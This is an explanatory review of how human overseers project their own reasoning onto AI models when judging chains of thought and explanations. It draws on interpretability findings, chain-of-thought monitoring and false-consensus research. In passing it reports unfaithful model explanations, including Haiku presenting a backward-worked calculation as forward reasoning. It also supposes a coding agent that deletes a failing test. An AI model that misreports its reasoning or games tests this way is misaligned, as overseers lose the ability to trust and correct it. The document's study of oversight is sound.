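# Self-Projection by Human Overseers When Judging Model Reasoning and Explanations

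## What overseers read, and what it means to project oneself onto a model

An overseer is a person who judges an AI model's output or reasoning in order to approve it, correct it, rate it or train the model on it. Overseers often rely on what the model writes about its own reasoning. Self-projection means expecting a model to think or choose as one would oneself, so different people expect different things of the same model. People also do this when they judge one another. Self-projection matters for oversight because overseers cannot see most of what happens inside a model, and the easiest way to fill in the rest is to assume the model solves a problem as they would.

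A simple addition problem shows how this could go wrong. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight language model from Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the rough size of the answer by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get about 92. The other worked out only the last digit, using a memorized rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, these give 95. The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It wrote that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, which is the method children learn in school. When the researchers traced the answer again within that longer conversation, they found the same internal components at work.

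Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to the model learning to explain sums separately from learning to do them. It learned to explain them by imitating explanations in its training text, and it learned to do them as training adjusted its internal connections. That adjustment did not require the model's method to match its explanation.

An overseer might see only the question, the answer and the explanation. The explanation has no arithmetic errors, ends in the right number, and is what the overseer would have written. These features make it easy to accept, but they aren't evidence of how the model reached 95.

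The tracing method behind this example works through a simplified stand-in for the model, and it gave its inventors satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Other work suggests that more than one model does arithmetic in ways not taught in school. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating these helices. But neither team showed explanations to readers. Lindsey and colleagues found a model giving a false account that people would find natural, but experiments on people are needed to learn whether they believe such accounts because they project themselves onto the model.

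### What an overseer does with each kind of evidence

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a language model writes before its final answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to write such text at length before they answer or act. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives a structural reason to read it. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, information moves up through a fixed stack of layers and can return to earlier layers only through the words already written. A long enough sequence of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. On easier tasks, the model may write out its steps merely because it tends to, and the reasoning behind its answer need not pass through the text.

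Overseers read chains of thought for signs of intended misbehaviour (Korbak and colleagues mention phrases as blunt as "Let's hack"), for the step where an answer went wrong, and for hints that a test of the model was faulty. Automated monitors do much of the first reading and can pass suspicious cases on for closer review. Outsiders often see less than the full text, and those who see only a summary are judging a retelling of the reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), as of May 2026 OpenAI showed its customers only summaries, while Anthropic's settings provided the full text, a model-written summary or nothing, with a default that varied by model.

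An explanation given after the answer, like Haiku's account of carrying the 1, calls for a different kind of care. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, distinguishes explaining a decision from justifying it. A justification gives reasons why the decision is good and need not describe how it was reached. Carrying the 1 is a sound justification of 95, but an overseer who wanted to know what the model did has received a justification instead of an explanation and can't tell this from the wording.

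A feature-importance map scores each part of the input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much it influenced the model's decision. It usually shows the scores as colours laid over the input (for images, researchers call it a saliency map). *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) treats such maps as claims about which parts of the input mattered. The overseer checks whether the bright areas fall where they should, for example on the bird and not on the branch. The map has no sentences explaining why those areas mattered or how the model interpreted them, so the overseer has to supply both.

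### Why the text resembles human reasoning

Language models first learn, in pre-training, to predict how documents continue, using a vast collection of human writing that includes books, articles, code and conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, point out that to continue a worked solution of 347 × 28, a model needs some grasp of multiplication, and to continue a story, it needs some model of what the characters want. Post-training then makes the model's replies as an assistant more helpful and accurate. Reasoning models go through further training that rewards correct final answers and mostly does not score the reasoning text. That text keeps the habits of human language from pre-training, but Korbak and colleagues warn that a great deal more reward-driven training could weaken them.

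So an overseer has some reason to treat a model somewhat like a person. Marks and colleagues recommend doing so, within limits. They argue that the model enacts a character, the Assistant, and that people can predict much of what an AI assistant does by asking what such a character would want. They are Anthropic researchers writing largely about their own company's models, and they say they are unsure how complete this account is. They also list errors that seem to fit it badly. For example, models with advanced mathematical ability have wrongly ranked 9.11 above 9.9 or miscounted the letter r in "strawberry". They interpret these errors as the result of limits in the system that carries out the character's human-like aims.

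If that is right, an overseer's guess about what a model is trying to do may be much safer than a guess about how it does it. Guessing how a model adds 36 and 59 is of the riskier kind. Guesses about chains of thought are harder to classify, because Marks and colleagues leave open whether a model treats its reasoning text as the Assistant's thinking or only as a computation that helps produce the Assistant's behaviour.

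### Faithfulness and plausibility

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output. Plausibility is how convincing it seems to its reader, whether or not it is faithful. In the addition example, Haiku's account of carrying the 1 is highly plausible and, as far as the tracing can show, unfaithful.

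A model's written reasoning can be faithful to its computation on one problem but not on another. When Haiku worked out the square root of 0.64, Lindsey and colleagues could see it computing the square root of 64, as its text implied. Haiku cannot directly compute the cosine of 23423. When a problem required that value and the user had offered an answer, Haiku worked backwards from the user's answer to find an intermediate value that would lead to it, but wrote the steps as if it had worked forwards.

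In Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasons. They argue that asking people to rate explanations does not help, because the ratings measure only plausibility. Raters cannot see the process they would have to compare the explanation with, and if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation.

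An explanation that helps readers make better decisions is not necessarily faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would quickly learn to trust the nicer-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model decided.

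The argument is slightly too strong as a general rule. In another run of the cosine problem, Haiku's text mentioned using a calculator, which Haiku did not have. A reader who knew this could reject the account without seeing the model's internals. But the reader would need a fact about the model from outside the text, and comparing the text with their own reasoning would not provide one. Faithfulness is also a matter of degree, since any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure those degrees.

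Whether reasoning is easy to follow is another separate question. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes scoring whether a person can read the reasoning and whether it includes all the steps needed for the answer. It leaves faithfulness to other tests.

### Self-projection and its neighbours

The sharpest definition of self-projection comes from economics. He, Shorrer and Xia (2026), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, asked people to make choices and then to predict what a chatbot would choose on a user's behalf. They distinguish self-projection from anthropomorphic projection, which is expecting a model to think or choose as people in general do. Their model of a person's forecast has three terms:

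forecast = ρ × (own choice) + (1 − ρ) × (average human choice) + r × (the AI's departure from that average)

Both ρ and r lie between 0 and 1. Someone who forecasts correctly has ρ = 0 and r = 1. Self-projection means ρ is above 0, and anthropomorphic projection means r is below 1.

In a hypothetical example, people on average would put $50 of $100 into a risky investment, and the AI puts in $80. Ann would invest $20 and Ben $80. If they self-project with ρ at one half, but allow fully for the AI's departure from the human average, Ann predicts $65 and Ben predicts $95. Their average is correct, but each is off by $15 in the direction of their own preference. If instead they do not self-project but allow for only half of the AI's departure, they both predict $65. This is anthropomorphic projection, and it produces an error they share.

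The addition example doesn't show which kind of projection is at work, because nearly everyone learned to carry the 1, so "as I would" and "as people do" give the same expectation. An overseer who privately rounds 59 up to 60, then subtracts 1, and assumes the model did the same would be a clearer case of self-projection. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on how people humanize machines, describes an influential theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley and colleagues in which people draw on knowledge of themselves and of humans in general. The review notes that the two are hard to separate.

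Self-projection is related to anthropomorphism and the curse of knowledge. Anthropomorphism is the broader habit of attributing motives, feelings or a personality to something nonhuman. In a 1944 experiment, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of two triangles and a circle moving about, and the viewers described the shapes as having intentions and emotions. A viewer can see the large triangle as a bully without expecting to act that way themselves. The curse of knowledge is the assumption that others know what one knows, and it concerns information more than ways of thinking.

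All four can occur when people review the same piece of work. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that edits software on its own, deletes a failing test. A reviewer who always repairs the code first had expected the agent to do the same, while a colleague who routinely clears out old tests had expected the deletion. Both were engaging in self-projection. They also both assume that the agent will make more mistakes on code that programmers find hard, which is anthropomorphic projection. One of them shows anthropomorphism by remarking that the agent got fed up with the test. The reviewer also knows that the test guarded a rule about refunds, and shows the curse of knowledge by judging the deletion reckless even though nobody had put that rule anywhere the agent could read it.

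He and colleagues defined their terms for choices with no single right answer, such as how much risk to take. Applying these terms to how a model reasons extends them beyond their original use, and evidence about choices may not hold for reasoning.

### Where projection can enter

Projection can begin before the overseer reads anything the model has written. In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) propose that people who have seen no explanation expect an AI to decide as they themselves would. They estimated that expectation by averaging many participants' predictions, so their figures describe a group rather than any one reader. An overseer who starts with this expectation will probably scrutinize answers that differ from their own and accept matching ones with little checking.

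Overseers can also project themselves onto a model when they interpret its text. On Yang and colleagues' theory, people judge a saliency map by comparing it with the one they would have drawn. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) suggests that people read a chain of thought by the rules of ordinary discourse and build a story about which step led to which. The wording can be a poor guide to how the steps are connected. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, describe a model that twice checked its work for a mistake while solving a geometry problem. They restarted the model many times from each point in the text to see how often it still reached its eventual answer. The first check made no difference to that rate, but the second, which was worded similarly, raised it from about 52% to about 94%.

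Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) also note, in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, that people may understand an actor, human or not, by imagining how they would have acted in its place, and may wrongly fill in whatever an explanation leaves out. In their running example, a self-driving car crashes after driving at 50 km/h in a 20 km/h zone because debris on its camera made it misread the sign. If the explanation omits the debris, a reader who has only ever sped on purpose may well conclude that the car ignored the limit.

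The last opening for self-projection is generalization, when the overseer extends an explanation to cases they have not seen. Jacovi and colleagues hold that the purpose of an explanation is to give the reader a picture of the system that new observations do not contradict. A person who can carry the 1 can add numbers of any length, and an overseer who believes Haiku's account will expect the same of Haiku. The two paths that Lindsey and colleagues traced for 36 + 59 do not guarantee this. But a correct answer of 95 fits Haiku's account and the traced paths equally well, so an overseer who checks only sums that Haiku gets right will find nothing to contradict Haiku's incorrect account.

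## Why people use themselves to predict other minds, and when that is sound

People can predict what someone else will do by applying what they have learned about how people behave, or by imagining what they would do in the same position. *Against Simulation* (Saxe, 2005) compares the learned knowledge to everyday physics, which people build up from observation, inference and instruction. The rival view, simulation theory, holds that observers use their own minds as models of other minds. Its supporters, Mitchell (2005) reports, point out that nobody has direct access to another person's mind, but everyone has constant experience of "a highly similar system", their own.

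A simulation of another mind can only be as good as the similarity between that mind and one's own. An overseer who imagines adding 36 and 59 will predict Haiku's answer correctly, but not its method. Research on how people judge one another helps separate reasonable predictions of this kind from unreasonable ones. Much of that research builds on a set of experiments published in 1977.

### The false consensus effect

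Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, gave each of 320 Stanford undergraduates one of four short stories that ended in a choice between two actions. In one story, a man outside a supermarket asks a shopper's opinion of the store, then reveals that a crew filmed the answer and asks to use it in a television commercial. The other stories were about paying or contesting a speeding ticket, writing a term paper alone or in a group, and voting on money for space exploration. The students estimated what percentage of their peers would choose each action, then said what they would do themselves.

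In all four stories, students who chose an action thought it was more common than students who rejected it did. Averaged over the stories, students who chose the first option estimated that 65.7% of their peers would choose it, while the others estimated 48.5%. This difference is the false consensus effect. People can show it even when they think most others would choose differently. In the supermarket story, students who would have refused permission still guessed that 57% of their peers would give it, while students who would have given it guessed 76%.

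Imagined choices might be a special case, so Ross and colleagues also asked 80 students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read either "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Students who agreed estimated that 62% of students would agree, while those who refused estimated 33%.

The students also rated the personality of people who made each choice, on traits such as shyness and cooperativeness, and they drew stronger conclusions about people who chose differently from themselves. On a combined score of how far these ratings departed from average, students who favoured the first option in a story gave about 55 to people who shared their choice and about 75 to people who did not. Students who favoured the other option gave about 65 and 80. They seemed to treat a choice unlike their own as a sign of character and one like their own as an ordinary response to the situation.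 A choice seems to look revealing largely because people think it is rare. When the researchers statistically controlled for the students' estimates of how common each choice was, the rater's own choice still had a clear effect on the personality ratings in only two of the four stories, and had none in the sandwich-board experiments.

An overseer who judged a model this way would think a step needed explaining only if they would not have taken it themselves, and would then look for some peculiarity in the model.

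The effect has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein and colleagues, 2018), a project that repeated published psychology experiments on large samples, ran the supermarket story with 7,205 people and the speeding-ticket story with 7,827. Both effects were somewhat larger than in 1977, whereas some other published effects in the same project shrank to almost nothing. *False Consensus Effect* (Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári) describes a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests that found a moderate effect overall. It also describes a 2024 study of lobbyists and journalists, who follow public opinion for a living but whose perceptions of it still reflected their own views.

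Ross and colleagues suggested several causes of the false consensus effect. People mix with others who resemble them, think most easily of what they would do themselves, and find it comforting to believe their choices are normal. They also fill in details that a description leaves out. A student who pictures a charming interviewer outside the supermarket will expect to sign the release and expect others to sign it too, without noticing that other students have pictured someone different. *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990) supports this last explanation, as it found a larger effect on questions that left more room for interpretation. Instructions to AI models often leave plenty of room too. An overseer who takes "clean up this file" to mean "fix the formatting" may never consider that the model could take it to mean "delete what is no longer used".

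### Dawes's defence

In 1989 Robyn Dawes argued that "false consensus" need not involve a mistake in reasoning, despite its name. If two groups of people give different estimates of the same quantity, at least one group is wrong, but both may have reasoned well from the evidence they had. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, give the example of a woman who enjoys Bergman films and a fiancé who does not. If each has only their own taste as evidence, she ought to think the films more popular than he does.

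Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs on new evidence, gives the size of the difference. Suppose someone has no idea how common a choice is, so that every possible share *p* of the population, from 0 to 1, seems equally likely. Their best estimate is 1/2. They then observe one randomly selected person making the choice. This would happen more often in a population where the choice is common, so high values of *p* gain weight and low values lose it, in proportion to *p* itself. The weight on each value becomes 2*p*, and the new best estimate is the weighted average:

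∫₀¹ *p* × 2*p* d*p* = 2/3

Someone who sees one person reject the choice uses the weights 2(1 − *p*) instead and arrives at 1/3. More generally, if *k* of *n* observed people make the choice, the best estimate is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). A person's own choice is a sample of one, so it should move their estimate from 1/2 to 2/3 if they made the choice, or to 1/3 if they rejected it.

The justified gap between the two groups is thus about 33 percentage points, nearly twice the gap Ross and colleagues found in their four stories. It is also larger than the gaps in their sandwich-board experiments and in the replications.

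| Experiment | Estimate by people who made the choice | Estimate by people who did not | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and colleagues, average of four stories | 65.7% | 48.5% | 17.2 |
| Ross and colleagues, sandwich board, imagined | 61.4% | 30.4% | 31.0 |
| Ross and colleagues, sandwich board, real | 62.2% | 33.0% | 29.2 |
| Klein and colleagues, supermarket | 69.2% | 43.4% | 25.8 |
| Klein and colleagues, speeding ticket | 72.5% | 48.8% | 23.7 |
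| Dawes's benchmark | 66.7% | 33.3% | 33.3 |

Dawes (1999) later complained that even some professional psychologists fail to see that one can infer something about a group from a single observation. He wrote that they call this inference a false consensus effect when the observation is about oneself.

Projection can also make people more accurate. Most people are in the majority on most questions, because majorities contain more people, so guessing that others are like oneself is usually right. In one of Krueger and Clement's experiments, students estimated how many people would agree with various statements. Their estimates tracked the true figures only weakly, with an average correlation of .07, which fell to .01 once the researchers removed the influence of the students' own opinions. Without projecting, these students would have had almost no idea which statements were popular. Projection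 makes people with unusual views or habits less accurate, and Pelham notes that false consensus effects are much more pronounced among people in the minority.

The weak point in the defence is its assumption that people start out knowing nothing about what others would choose. Few people have no idea at all whether shoppers like to appear in commercials. Someone who has already seen other people choose should give their own choice less weight. Under the formula, with 20 observations, changing one of them from a yes to a no moves the estimate by only 1/22, or about 4.5 points. The 33-point benchmark is for people who know only their own choice, so a gap smaller than that does not prove that anyone reasoned correctly.

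### Projection beyond what the evidence justifies

Krueger and Clement tested whether people really treat themselves as a sample of one or only appear to. In their first experiment, 122 undergraduates at Brown University said whether they agreed with 40 statements from a standard personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry". They then estimated what percentage of adults would agree with each statement. The questionnaire's manual supplied the true percentages.

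For each student, the researchers calculated the error on each statement by subtracting the true percentage from the estimate, then correlated these errors with the student's own answers. If students projected by the right amount, their errors would not depend on whether they agreed with a statement, and the correlation would be about zero. A positive correlation means that a student overestimated agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to the ones they rejected. Krueger and Clement called this the "truly false consensus effect". The correlation averaged .16, which is modest but clearly above zero.

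Some of the students had first read a short explanation of the bias and a request to avoid it, some saw the true percentage after every estimate, and some got both. None of this reduced their tendency to favour their own answers. The average correlation was .12 among students who got no help and .22 among those who got both kinds, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Seeing the true percentages did cut the average error from about 22 points to about 19, because students learned to avoid extreme guesses.

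The .16 may partly reflect students mistaking themselves for typical adults. They were estimating the views of adults in general, but on one statement that the researchers used again later, "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly", 61% of the students agreed, compared with 47% of a national sample. Someone who projects by the right amount onto fellow students will project too much onto the whole country. That is an error about which population one belongs to, and a Bayesian could make it too.

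Krueger and Clement's other experiments avoid much of this difficulty by giving people new evidence and observing how they use it. In one, 97 students gave their own answer to the statement about criticism and learned the answer of one other person, whom they believed a computer had picked at random. Each answer is a sample of one, so the two should count equally. In the students' final estimates, their own answer made a difference of about 21 points and the stranger's made a difference of about 10. The students expected the stranger to project almost exactly as much as they did themselves, but this didn't lead them to correct their own estimates.

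The third experiment used larger samples of strangers. In it, 222 students read about the sandwich-board study and estimated what percentage of its participants had agreed to wear the sign. The researchers then asked them to suppose they had met one participant, then 3, and finally 20, all of whom had agreed. At the start, students who would have worn the sign gave estimates about 20 points higher than students who would have refused. After 20 strangers, the gap was still about 15 points, when about 4.5 would have been justified. Both groups also learned too little from the strangers. By the formula, their final estimates should have been about 95%, but the willing students reached only 67% and the unwilling ones 52%.

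Another 97 students did the same task with an urn of red and blue chips in unknown proportions. After one blue chip is drawn, the right estimate for blue is 67%, by the same calculation that Dawes applied to people's own choices, but three quarters of the students stayed at 50%. This result is the best evidence in the paper against the idea that people are intuitive statisticians, because if they applied Bayes's rule to their own choices, one would expect them to apply it to a chip too. They seem to ignore a single observation unless it is their own choice.

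Dawes was right that good reasoning could produce a gap as large as the one Ross and colleagues found, but that doesn't show that good reasoning caused it. Krueger and Clement suspect that people automatically associate themselves with what is normal. This association leads to sensible estimates when people know little else, but it leads to the same estimates when they know a great deal. A weakness of their third experiment is that students may have found it hard to believe that 20 volunteers all made the same choice, which could explain why they changed their estimates so little. It does not easily explain why the estimates of students who would have agreed and students who would have refused stayed so far apart.

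### Starting from oneself and stopping too soon

Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed a more detailed account of how self-projection works. People start with their own view of a situation and adjust it in small jumps, stopping at the first estimate that could plausibly be the other person's view. Because they approach the range of plausible views from their own side, they tend to stop at its near edge.

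In the first of five experiments, 70 students at the University of Chicago read stories about a man called Tom. In one, Tom goes to see a comedian and either loves the show or hates it. Every student then heard the same recorded message, in which Tom tells his friend Steve that he has to see for himself how hilarious the comedian is. Some students judged whether Tom meant this sarcastically. Others predicted whether Steve, who did not know what Tom thought of the show, would hear it as sarcastic.

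The researchers scored the answers from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Across all the stories, students who judged Tom's meaning averaged 0.61 when they had read that things went badly for him and −0.52 when things went well, a difference of 1.13. For students who predicted Steve's reaction, the difference was 0.61. It should have been zero, because Steve would hear the same words in the same flat voice either way. The students allowed for Steve knowing less than they did, but this removed only about half of the difference.

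Other experiments in the series fit the same account. People took longer to say that someone else would see something differently than to say that the person would see it the same way they did. They relied on their own view more under time pressure and less when they had an incentive to be accurate. Epley and colleagues also cite work in which participants followed a partner's instructions to move objects, some of which the partner could not see. Participants often looked first at an object that only they could see, and sometimes reached for it, before settling on the right one.

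On this account, an overseer who reads Haiku's explanation of its sum would start by assuming that it carried the 1, find that the text fits, and stop there. A hurried overseer would be more likely to keep that first assumption. But these experiments tested how people judge what others know or perceive, so they are closer to the curse of knowledge than to projecting a way of reasoning. They did not test whether people adjust in the same way when they picture how a model solves a problem.

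Epley and colleagues also say that starting from oneself makes sense because people's senses work in much the same way, so others can reasonably be expected to experience the world similarly. They add that people may not start from themselves at all when the target belongs to a radically different group and their own view seems irrelevant.

### Similarity as the control on projection

In *Inside the Mind Reader's Toolkit*, Ames (2004) proposed that when people infer what others think, want or feel, they project onto those who seem generally similar to them and use group stereotypes for those who don't. Three studies that manipulated perceived similarity supported this.

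Robbins and Krueger (2005) combined 48 studies in a meta-analysis, as reported in Riketta and Sacramento (2008), *'They Cooperate With Us, So They Are Like Me'*. People's descriptions of themselves had an average correlation of .46 with their descriptions of their own group and .13 with their descriptions of groups they did not belong to. This is roughly the pattern that Dawes's argument recommends, because a person's own choice is a sample from their own group and is much weaker evidence about people outside it.

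*Strategies for the inference of mental states* (Ishii and Takezawa, 2017) reports four replications of Ames's work, and in all of them people projected to the same degree whether or not the other person seemed similar. The claim that a passing impression of similarity determines whether people project now looks doubtful, though far more data support a difference in projection between one's own group and other groups. Similarity may also not be all that matters. When Riketta and Sacramento described two groups as cooperating rather than competing, people saw the other group as more like themselves, and differences in how similar the two groups seemed did not account for this.

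An AI assistant is plainly an outsider in some respects, but it also writes fluent prose, often in the first person, and cooperates with its user. The research on groups therefore gives no firm prediction of how much people will project onto an AI assistant, so researchers have had to measure this directly by comparing forecasts about AI with forecasts about people.

### Does the defence extend to AI?

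Dawes's argument treats one's own choice as evidence about a group because one belongs to it, a condition that is easy to overlook when the target is another person. In Krueger and Clement's statistical version, people should regard themselves as single cases drawn at random from the population they are judging. This is close enough to true for a Stanford student guessing about Stanford students. An overseer is not a member of any population of language models, so their own choice is evidence about a model's choice only if something connects the two.

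It is easy to extend the arithmetic to allow for a partial connection. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability *c* that the model will choose as a randomly selected person would, and that otherwise their own choice tells them nothing about it. With no other information, an overseer who would make the choice should put the model's chance of making it at

*c* × 2/3 + (1 − *c*) × 1/2 = 1/2 + *c*/6

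and an overseer who would not should put it at 1/2 − *c*/6. The justified gap between them is *c*/3. If the model is certain to choose like a random person, the gap is the full 33 points. If *c* is 0.3, it is 10 points, and if there is no connection, it is zero. The disagreement about projecting onto AI is largely a disagreement about *c*.

Training gives overseers a reason to treat their own answers as strong evidence about a model's. After pre-training, a language model's output is roughly a sample from what human writers would have written. If a model's answers to some kind of question follow the same distribution as people's answers, an overseer's own answer is informative about them even if the model doesn't think as people do, just as one chip drawn from an urn is informative about the next. The distributions seem most likely to match on matters of taste, wording and everyday judgment,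 which make up much of human writing.

Even so, the connection between an overseer and a model is looser than that between two students. The relevant population is the people who wrote the training text, and the overseer may be as unusual among them as the Brown students were among adults. Post-training then pushes the model toward one assistant character, which the developer helped choose and which may differ from most people in its caution or politeness.

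The argument from training also supports anthropomorphic projection more directly than self-projection. If a model resembles people in general, the best guide to its behavior is what people in general do, and an overseer's own choice is useful only as evidence of that. The forecasting formula of He and colleagues already includes the average human choice, so someone who forecasts correctly gives their own choice no weight. But a forecaster who does not know that average has a good reason to give their own choice some weight. Researchers who find self-projection onto AI need to allow for this before calling all of it a bias.

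The case against projecting onto models is that they work differently from people. Simulation theory assumes that the other mind works much like one's own, whereas Dawes's argument does not depend on how either mind works. Epley and colleagues' reason for starting from oneself is that people share the same kinds of eyes and ears, which does not apply to a system that takes in text as numbers. A model can also reach the same answer as a person by a different method, as Haiku did with its sum. A match on the problems an overseer has seen is therefore weaker evidence of a match on other problems than it would be between two people who learned the same method at school.

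An overseer's own answer can also be informative when the overseer and the model do not belong to a common population. *Learning about and from others' prudence, impatience or laziness* treats people as if there were one best policy for handling risk, delay or effort, and each person received a noisy signal of it. Under these assumptions, false consensus follows from sound inference, because each person's own attitude is evidence of the best policy, and others are receiving signals of that same policy. Similarly, if a capable model was trained to give correct answers, an overseer who is confident that a sum is 95 has good reason to expect the model to answer 95. But this supports predictions only about the answer. It doesn't support predictions about the method, since many methods lead to 95 and training for correct answers does not favour the one the overseer learned. Nor does it support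 predictions about mistakes, because a shared aim of answering correctly gives no reason to expect the same wrong answer.

Projection is therefore fairly reliable when overseers use it to guess a model's answer to a question with a clear solution, or its choice in a situation that people often write about. It is much less reliable for guessing how the model got there, which is what judging its reasoning usually requires.

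Projection is a substitute for observation, and a model is unusually easy to observe. An overseer can give a model the same problem 20 times, or 20 variants of it, which few human colleagues would agree to. Each run is a sample of the model's own behavior, so after 20 runs the overseer's own choice should count for very little in predicting the model's. In Krueger and Clement's study, students who were shown the choices of 20 strangers still gave their own choice almost as much weight as before.

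## How far people expect a model to decide as they would

Few users have given a chatbot the same problem 20 times, so they have to guess what it will choose. To measure how far these guesses follow people's own preferences, He and colleagues recruited 300 people in the United States in January 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. The participants first made nine choices for themselves, then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose on a user's behalf in the same nine problems and one new one.

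Most of the problems are standard in experimental economics. In two, people decided how many tokens to bet on a gamble. In another, they said how many tokens in 60 days they would value as much as 150 tokens in 30 days. In four, they decided how many tokens to give to a stranger, who in some versions received double or half the amount given. The last two were games. One was a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players earns more by defecting, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. In the other, everyone guessed a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two thirds of the average won. A thousand tokens paid one dollar, so the stakes were real but small.

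Most of these problems have no answer that is right for everyone. Two people who give a stranger different amounts may both be doing what they prefer, so their choices reveal preferences that the researchers could look for in each person's predictions.

Before predicting, participants read the researchers' instructions to the chatbot, which described it as a decision-making agent and assistant for a busy user. Participants earned 100 tokens, or ten cents, for each prediction within 10% of the chatbot's average answer. The researchers did not tell them that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. It had to reply with only a number or a letter, so participants had no reasoning to read. Before collecting any data, the researchers filed a public plan, *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025), which fixed the sample size, both hypotheses about projection and the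 main calculations. This left them little room to pick favourable results afterwards.

### Telling the two projections apart

In He and colleagues' forecasting formula, ρ is the weight people give to their own choice rather than the average human choice, and r is how much of the AI's departure from that average they account for.

The two parameters affect the data in different ways. When the researchers average everyone's forecasts, ρ drops out, because people who give more than average offset people who give less:

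average forecast = average human choice + r × (the AI's choice − average human choice)

So r measures how far the group's average forecast moves from what people do toward what the AI does, and a lower r means more anthropomorphic projection. By contrast, ρ measures how forecasts differ within the group. Generous people expect more generosity from the model than selfish people do. Since everyone is predicting the same model's answer to the same question, that difference has to come from the forecasters, which is why ρ measures self-projection.

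In the simplest giving problem, each person had 100 tokens. People gave away 27.27 on average and GPT-4o gave away 48.94, a difference of 21.67. On average, people predicted that GPT-4o would give away 31.68, only 4.41 above the human average. As a group, they allowed for about a fifth of the real difference (4.41 / 21.67 ≈ 0.20). This ratio, which He and colleagues call relative prediction accuracy, would be 0 if the average prediction matched the average human choice and 1 if it matched the model's.

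For the same problem, ρ was 0.347, so people's predictions for the model rose by about a third of a token for each extra token they gave themselves. On average, someone who gave nothing would predict 31.68 − 0.347 × 27.27, or about 22 tokens, and someone who gave 50 would predict 31.68 + 0.347 × 22.73, or about 40. Both predictions are too low, the first by about 27 tokens and the second by about 9. The more generous person is closer only because GPT-4o was also generous, not because they know more about AI.

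| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's average choice | Relative accuracy | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet from 100 tokens | 31.99 | 36.48 | 11.77 | 0.154 | 0.368 |
| Bet from 200 tokens | 91.80 | 96.84 | 123.10 | 0.161 | 0.442 |
| Tokens in 60 days worth 150 in 30 days | 300.48 | 282.26 | 174.85 | 0.145 | 0.459 |
| Give from 100 tokens | 27.27 | 31.68 | 48.94 | 0.204 | 0.347 |
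| Give from 300 tokens | 80.36 | 90.38 | 142.61 | 0.161 | 0.435 |
| Give from 100, stranger gets double | 28.92 | 32.61 | 64.02 | 0.105 | 0.493 |
| Give from 100, stranger gets half | 27.89 | 29.70 | 38.59 | 0.170 | 0.383 |
| Prisoner's dilemma (% cooperating) | 57.33 | 51.17 | 10.08 | 0.130 | 0.149 |
| Guess two thirds of the average | 50.65 | 48.57 | 24.13 | 0.078 | 0.401 |

Both kinds of projection appeared in all nine problems. Relative accuracy ranged from 0.08 to 0.20 and ρ from 0.15 to 0.49. The lowest ρ came from the prisoner's dilemma, where it means that people who cooperated put the model's chance of cooperating about 15 percentage points higher than people who defected did. Ross and colleagues found a similar average gap of 17 points when students estimated their peers' choices.

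The relative accuracy of 0.154 for the smaller bet overstates how well participants predicted GPT-4o's choice, because the measure ignores direction. Participants bet 32 tokens on average and GPT-4o bet 12, but they predicted it would bet 36, which is further from its actual bet than their own average was. The forecast formula would give an r of about −0.2 for this problem.

People's own choices accounted for 8% to 25% of the variation in their predictions. A ρ of 0.35 therefore describes a tendency across many people, and any one person's prediction could be far from that trend.

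He and colleagues also considered a simpler account, in which people's expectations mix only their own choice and the model's actual choice. ρ and r would then add up to 1, but their sums ranged from 0.28 to 0.60, and even the upper ends of the uncertainty ranges were below 1. In the simplest giving problem, the formula puts a weight of about 0.35 on one's own choice, 0.20 on the model's actual choice and 0.45 on what people do on average.

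### Memory, experience and predictions about people

Participants made their own choices a few minutes before they made their predictions, so they might have reused their answers. To test for this, the tenth problem had them predict how many of 200 tokens the chatbot would give away, a choice they had not made themselves. People who had given 10 more tokens out of 100 in the other giving problems still predicted, on average, 8.5 more out of 200. Choices in the giving problems accounted for 10% to 18% of the variation in these predictions, while choices in the two gambles accounted for less than 4%. This makes it unlikely that some people just enter high numbers everywhere, and suggests that people were projecting their generosity in particular.

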